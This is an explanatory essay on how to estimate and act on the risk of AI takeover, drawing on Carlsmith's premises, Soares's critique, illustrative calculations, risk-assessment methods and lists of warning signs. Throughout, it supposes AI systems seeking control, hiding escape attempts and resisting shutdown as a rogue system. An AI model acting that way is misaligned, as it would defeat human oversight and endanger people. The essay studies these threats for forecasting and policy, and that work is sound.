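| 1% | Never worth it | 10% | 2% |

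If the threshold is 1%, people who put the risk at 3%, 10% and 50% should all support the precaution, so they don't need to settle whose estimate is right. Another of Hanania's commenters thought the policy should be much the same at 2% as at 17%. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% should reject this precaution but accept one that removes as much of the risk for a third of the cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning for pandemics. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report that warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Worldwide, that would have been about $8 billion to $15 billion a year, against a loss of around $4.5 trillion. If preparation prevented half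 of the loss, it would pay for itself, even without counting the lives saved, as long as such a pandemic came at least once every 150 to 300 years. That frequency is plausible, given that the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions.

For AI, the effects of a policy are uncertain as well as p. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we don't know whether a policy would do good or harm, or how much. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it might also leave thousands of applications dependent on one model, all with the same hidden flaw. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of increasing it by a tenth. On average, it removes only 2% of the risk, so the value of p above which the measure in the example is justified rises from 1% to 5%. If the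 two chances were equal, no value of p could justify the measure.

Even from a perfect estimate of p, no one could learn which precautions work. Harford describes a computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether customers would want that power in the mainframes it sold or in laptops and games consoles.

The harm from restricting AI is also hard to state in money. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that limits on AI would similarly prevent useful work and expand the government's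 powers with each new technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. Governments could hire more technical experts, require developers to be more open, protect whistleblowers, build early-warning systems and collect incident reports. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would help against terrorists whether or not they use AI. People with very different estimates of the risk could support all these measures. The same reader who questioned their certainty added that policies should also help if the risk is high, and agreement is harder here. Narayanan and Kapoor want to promote the open release of models because it helps defenders and prevents a few companies from becoming too powerful, but they admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. A long pause in AI development,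 by contrast, might be very valuable if the danger is real but would waste a great deal if it isn't.

The formula also gives absurd results if L is large enough. Some people include everyone who might ever have been born in the loss from extinction. If that makes L a million times larger, the 1% threshold falls to one in a hundred million, and almost any story about the end of the world would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. The same reasoning also counts against any precaution, because someone can always imagine a tiny chance that the precaution would cause the disaster.

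One could cap L or ignore probabilities below some level, though any particular limit would be somewhat arbitrary. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, would stop multiplying probabilities by L altogether. He recommends proposing several courses of action, criticising them as thoroughly as the decision warrants and choosing the one that best withstands the criticism. That would rule out most invented disasters, but people would still have to judge how much to spend on the real ones.

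The comparison with Pascal does not apply to everyone who is worried. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction at 10%, about the chance of rolling a total of five with two dice, and people can take a risk that large seriously without counting unborn generations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures with billions of lives at stake, so a government should be very sure that the 1% is more than a guess.

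## What would a reasoned estimate have to rest on?

A forecaster who says only "10%" gives other people no way to find mistakes in her reasoning. If she divides the claim into steps and gives each a probability, they can at least see where they disagree with her. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021.

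### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and act on them. And they understand the world well enough to take into account what they would gain from power over people.

His six premises cover the period up to 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith published their answers in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

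| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
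| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought people would probably build such systems and find it hard to make them safe, and they were more worried about this than Carlsmith was. They were much less worried than he was about the consequences, because they expected the damage to stay limited.

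Carlsmith points out that the last premise is partly a question of values, because it concerns how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently. A takeover requires only the first five premises. Multiplying their probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of takeover on Carlsmith's estimates and about 0.5% on the superforecasters', roughly a tenfold difference.

Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his overall estimate was now above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers could not tell which ones he had revised. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he called the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future "double-digit", this time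 without a deadline. He planned to accept shares in Anthropic and acknowledged that they might distort his incentives.

Twelve reviewers of the original work also gave overall estimates, with a median of a little under 3%. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, from Soares. Much of this gap came from the premise that safe versions would be harder to build. Thorstad gave it a probability of 0.1%, while Soares gave a similar premise 95%.

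### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about 50%. The number of steps then largely determines the answer, since multiplying six such probabilities gives 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these figures.

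Soares thinks the probabilities should become more extreme towards the end of the list. If the early steps of a surprising story come true, they probably share a cause, and whoever told the story probably had some real insight. He found this hard to do himself. His numbers for a three-step version gave 77%, but when he quickly filled in all six steps he got 69%.

He also showed that the same method can produce alarming results. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Multiplying moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

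Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. He included a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and it also came to about 5%. This is a weak check because he had tried to make the versions agree. His better reply is that some events do require several things to happen. Being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires all three. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he warned that failing to break a claim into steps can hide how much has to happen for it to come true. He also doubted Soares's list, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare or with a mediocre research culture.

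He did concede that he had been thinking of raising his figure for the fifth premise, because a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage may be close to losing control of them altogether.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objects that Carlsmith's steps count avoiding a catastrophe as success. Lifland would instead define success as reaching a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The difference matters for any estimate with a deadline, because the world could reach the end of 2040 without a takeover and still be in great danger in 2041.

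Forecasters can look for this bias by estimating the whole event directly as well as step by step. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He might have missed some routes when he listed the steps, or a vivid story might have inflated his overall estimate. Either way, the gap would have given him a reason to recheck his numbers.

There is also no single correct list of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the condition that some systems know they are AI and can tell whether they are still in training. In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith used only two claims, that AI systems might become able to disempower humanity and that they might be motivated to. He asked listeners who found the idea of such powerful AI silly to suppose they were wrong, and then to judge how likely the systems would be to use their power. People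 easily forget to do this. Someone who doubts that powerful AI is coming may count that doubt several times by letting it lower every later probability too.

### An imaginary calculation for 2040

The example below divides a takeover by 2040 into four steps. First, AI systems have to exist that could take and keep control if they had enough access. Second, people have to deploy them widely and give them real powers, such as control of money, computers and machines. Third, some of the systems have to seek control. Fourth, people have to fail to stop them before the end of 2040. The number for each step is its probability if the earlier steps have happened.

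All the inputs are imaginary. The results are nobody's estimates, and the middle column deserves no more trust than the others.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low | Middle result if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems exist | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| People deploy them widely with real powers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.3% to 4.3% |
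| They seek control | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 14 | 0.7% to 10.1% |
| People fail to stop them | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.6% to 9.6% |
| Takeover by 2040 | 0.04% | 3.6% | 48% | About 1,300 | |

None of the inputs is very extreme, yet the highest result is about 1,300 times the lowest. Two steps, whether AI systems seek control and whether people fail to stop them, together account for a 224-fold difference, while capability and deployment together account for less than a sixfold difference.

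If everyone learned for certain that capable systems would exist by 2040, the three results would become 0.1%, 6% and 53%, so the disagreement would be nearly as wide as before. This depends on the inputs, and someone who doubts that such systems are possible could choose a much lower number for capability. But the two sides in FRI's adversarial collaboration also disagreed mainly about the later steps.

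The calculation also goes wrong if someone treats the steps as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to supervise. If it is, the systems seek control with probability 0.45, and people fail to stop an attempt with probability 0.55. If it isn't, both probabilities are 0.05. The averages are 0.25 and 0.3, as in the middle column. But most attempts happen when AI is hard to supervise, so the chance that people fail to stop an attempt rises to 0.5, and the result rises from 3.6% to 6%.

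A connection can also lower the result. If an early attempt frightens people into taking better precautions, they are more likely to stop the next one.

The four steps leave out gradual disempowerment, so a full estimate would need a separate calculation of its probability. If that probability were 2% and independent of the four-step route, the chance of a takeover by either route would be 5.5% with the middle inputs.

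Dividing the estimate into steps also makes it possible to calculate how much a precaution would reduce the risk. Sarma and colleagues complain that officials can learn little from a forecast of 20% about whether anything they do would change it, and recommend forecasting the risk under particular decisions. In the middle column, a policy that halved both the chance that systems seek control and the chance that people fail to stop them would cut the result from 3.6% to 0.9%. A policy that only reduced the chance of deployment from 0.8 to 0.5 would cut it to 2.3%.

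### Averaging the answers

Averaging the three results can give very different compromises, depending on the method. The ordinary average is 17%. Another common method is to turn each probability into odds, multiply the three odds together and take the cube root. This gives the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to a probability of 2.3%. The two answers differ by a factor of about seven.

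The ordinary average depends mostly on the highest number. If the most sceptical result were a hundred times lower, the average would still be 17%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.5%. The geometric mean's sensitivity to low numbers is a serious weakness here, because few people can say whether their very low estimate should be one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a smaller case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10% and you have no idea which to trust. It favours the ordinary average, which is 5.5%, over the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2%. The ordinary average is right if exactly one expert has the correct model and it is equally likely to be either of them. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are answering the same question from noisy evidence, and some studies of ordinary forecasts have found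 it more accurate.

Estimating the risk of AI takeover seems closer to choosing between rival models. Either training tends to produce systems that seek control or it doesn't, and a halfway position may not describe any possible world. That is a reason to use the ordinary average. But giving the three columns equal weight is also a judgement, and adding a second sceptic with the same low inputs would reduce the average from 17% to 13%. Neither method can replace evidence about the steps.

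### What engineers do about accidents that have never happened

Nuclear engineers also had to judge the risk of accidents that no reactor had yet suffered. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces their method, probabilistic risk assessment, to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century.

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by starting with a fault and tracing what happens if each safety system works or fails. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails one time in 10. Radiation would escape about once in a million years. If a flood that disables every safety system at once also comes once in 10,000 years, the total risk is about a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the flood. Engineers therefore look hard for causes that could defeat several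 defences together. For AI, one such cause would be a hidden fault in a model whose copies both do the work and check it.

The method assumes that people can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considers this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and reach decisions by a process that is hard to inspect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version in which assessors work methodically through a broad range of hazards, including harm to society, instead of choosing the ones people already talk about.

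This would make it harder to overlook a route to takeover, but it would not supply the probabilities. Engineers know roughly how often a pump fails because they have observed thousands of pumps. There is no comparable record for AI systems able to take over. For the later steps, a risk assessment can show which judgements an estimate depends on, but people still have to make those judgements.

### Who could supply the evidence

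Each step calls for different evidence, and different people have it.

| Step | Useful evidence | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems exist | Results on long, private tasks; the share of AI research that AI does; the resulting speed of progress | Developers, with outside testers checking |
| People deploy them widely with real powers | Counts of which banks, grids, factories and armed forces let AI act without approval, and whether they can still work without it | Regulators, insurers, operators of infrastructure |
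| They seek control | Experiments on the leading models, records of ordinary use, studies of the models' internal workings | Developers and outside researchers with deep access |
| People fail to stop them | Surprise drills, detection times, tests of shutdown procedures | Governments, cloud companies, developers |

The evidence on deployment may be the easiest to collect, since that mostly requires asking organisations what they have allowed their AI systems to do. A government could order such a survey without first settling any dispute about superintelligence.

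Evidence that systems won't seek control is much harder to get from tests alone, even if the models don't realise they are being tested. If 3,000 independent runs show no attempt, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the rate of attempts is below about one in 1,000 runs. To say with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without an attempt. Even then, the result would not show how the systems would behave if they had a real chance to take over.

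*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at American and Chinese AI companies. It calls for research on whether AI systems can undermine human control and whether they tend to do so. It also calls for clear red lines that people can apply in practice. For example, a ban on using any model that has copied itself outside its test environment would be much easier to apply than a ban on "dangerous autonomy".

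Several of their other priorities would also help with an estimate. They want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check whether the AI systems that supervise other AI can be trusted, now that developers have automated much of their own oversight. They also want measurements of how much AI research AI does, and they want outside authorities to know when companies use powerful models internally. Researchers cannot yet do most of this well, so the agenda is also a fair list of what present estimates lack.

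A *safety case* could bring such evidence together. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil often have to make one for their installations, and an AI developer could do the same before it used a new model. The developer might argue that the model is unable to take over, that it would not try, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Critics could then challenge each claim separately, much as Carlsmith's reviewers challenged his premises.

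Once developers can no longer argue that their models are unable to take over, a safety case would have to depend on the model's aims and on the safeguards, where the evidence is poorest. A company may also start from the conclusion it wants and collect support for it. A regulator could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to argue from the same records that the system is unsafe.

That team would need access to the records. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies would help. An evaluator working there every day could see the tests a company abandoned as well as those it published, and could count how many runs it took to produce each reported incident. She could also watch a model during internal use, before any customer had it. The METR investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had far too little time to do this. But evaluators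 who stay for years may come to share the company's assumptions, so it would make sense to rotate them and let them publish conclusions without its approval.

### How far one piece of evidence should move an estimate

Suppose someone gives a takeover by 2040 a 10% chance, then sees a sign that is three times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to 25%.

To see why, imagine 100 worlds like ours, 10 of which are heading for a takeover. The sign appears in 6 of those 10 (60%) and in 18 of the other 90 (20%). Of the 24 worlds with the sign, 6 are heading for a takeover, which is 25%. If she looks for the sign and doesn't find it, she is in one of the other 76 worlds. Only 4 of those are heading for a takeover, so her estimate should fall to about 5%.

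The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the first number by three gives 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%.

The same sign would move the three results of the imaginary calculation from 0.04% to 0.11%, from 3.6% to 10% and from 48% to 73%. Everyone would have reasoned correctly, and the most sceptical forecaster would still see almost no danger. She would need about seven independent signs of this strength to get near 50%. People whose first estimates are far apart can therefore respond sensibly to the same evidence for years and still disagree.

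The two averages also respond differently to new evidence. If the three forecasters update first and then take an ordinary average, they get 28%, but if they average first and then update, they get 38%. With the geometric mean of the odds, they get 6.6% in either order. This consistency is the main theoretical argument for using the geometric mean, although it doesn't help if one of the three has misunderstood the problem.

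The difficult part is deciding how much weight to give a piece of evidence. This means estimating how likely that evidence would be in a world heading for a takeover and in a world that isn't, and nobody has a record of either. Forecasters could at least write down both estimates before the evidence arrives. Otherwise, an alarmed person can easily read every incident as a warning, and a sceptic can read every repaired incident as proof that repairs work.

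### Signs to watch for before 2040

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which developments would force people to reconsider their assumptions. They give two examples: AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both would be important, but they mainly concern whether capable systems will exist. In the middle column, raising that input from 0.6 to 0.9 only raises the result from 3.6% to 5.4%. The triggers also need exact rules. One person could say that GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly reached the first trigger and another that it was far from it, depending on how METR counted Sol's cheating.

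A useful set of signs would cover all four steps and include some that could lower an estimate.

| Step | Should raise an estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems exist | Outsiders confirm that AI finishes projects of several weeks without help or cheating, and each gain in research speed is larger than the last | Progress stays slow for several years although companies keep spending heavily |
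| People deploy them widely with real powers | Grids, weapons or chip factories come to depend on AI that staff can no longer replace | Operators regularly run essential services for days with the AI switched off |
| They seek control | Models from rival companies cooperate to escape supervision when no task calls for it | Attempts to evade control become rarer as models grow more capable, in records that outsiders have checked |
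| People fail to stop them | A rogue system survives for weeks while governments try to shut it down | Defenders repeatedly find and stop realistic test agents without advance warning |

None of these signs would be decisive. A fall in observed attempts to evade control, for example, should count for little unless researchers can rule out that models are hiding them.

A serious incident that people contain is especially hard to interpret because it raises the probability at one step and lowers it at another. Suppose it doubles the middle column's chance that systems seek control, from 0.25 to 0.5, but the response to it halves the chance that people fail to stop them, from 0.3 to 0.15. The two changes cancel out, so the overall estimate is still 3.6%.

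Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how people would respond to an AI disaster. Soares calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and expected the world to squander it. He expects the same after an AI disaster, since companies would say the system failed only because it was too stupid. He also thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people might never get such a warning.

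Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone regains control. He expects this would lead to bans and intense international cooperation. He also notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in some countries, and that people have largely avoided human cloning, although they are generally tempted by new technologies.

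Pauses and proposed laws followed the incidents of 2026, even though those incidents did far less harm than the disaster Carlsmith imagined. This gives his view some support. We would learn more about people's ability to stop a takeover from seeing whether the laws pass, and whether companies obey them when a competitor is close behind, than from another statement of concern.

An estimate for 2040 should also fall as years pass without capable systems. If they still don't exist at the end of 2036, someone using the middle inputs might lower the first input from 0.6 to 0.2, which would reduce the result to 1.2%. Her estimate for 2060 might hardly change, because the delay would give people more time to prepare but would not be evidence that they had used it.
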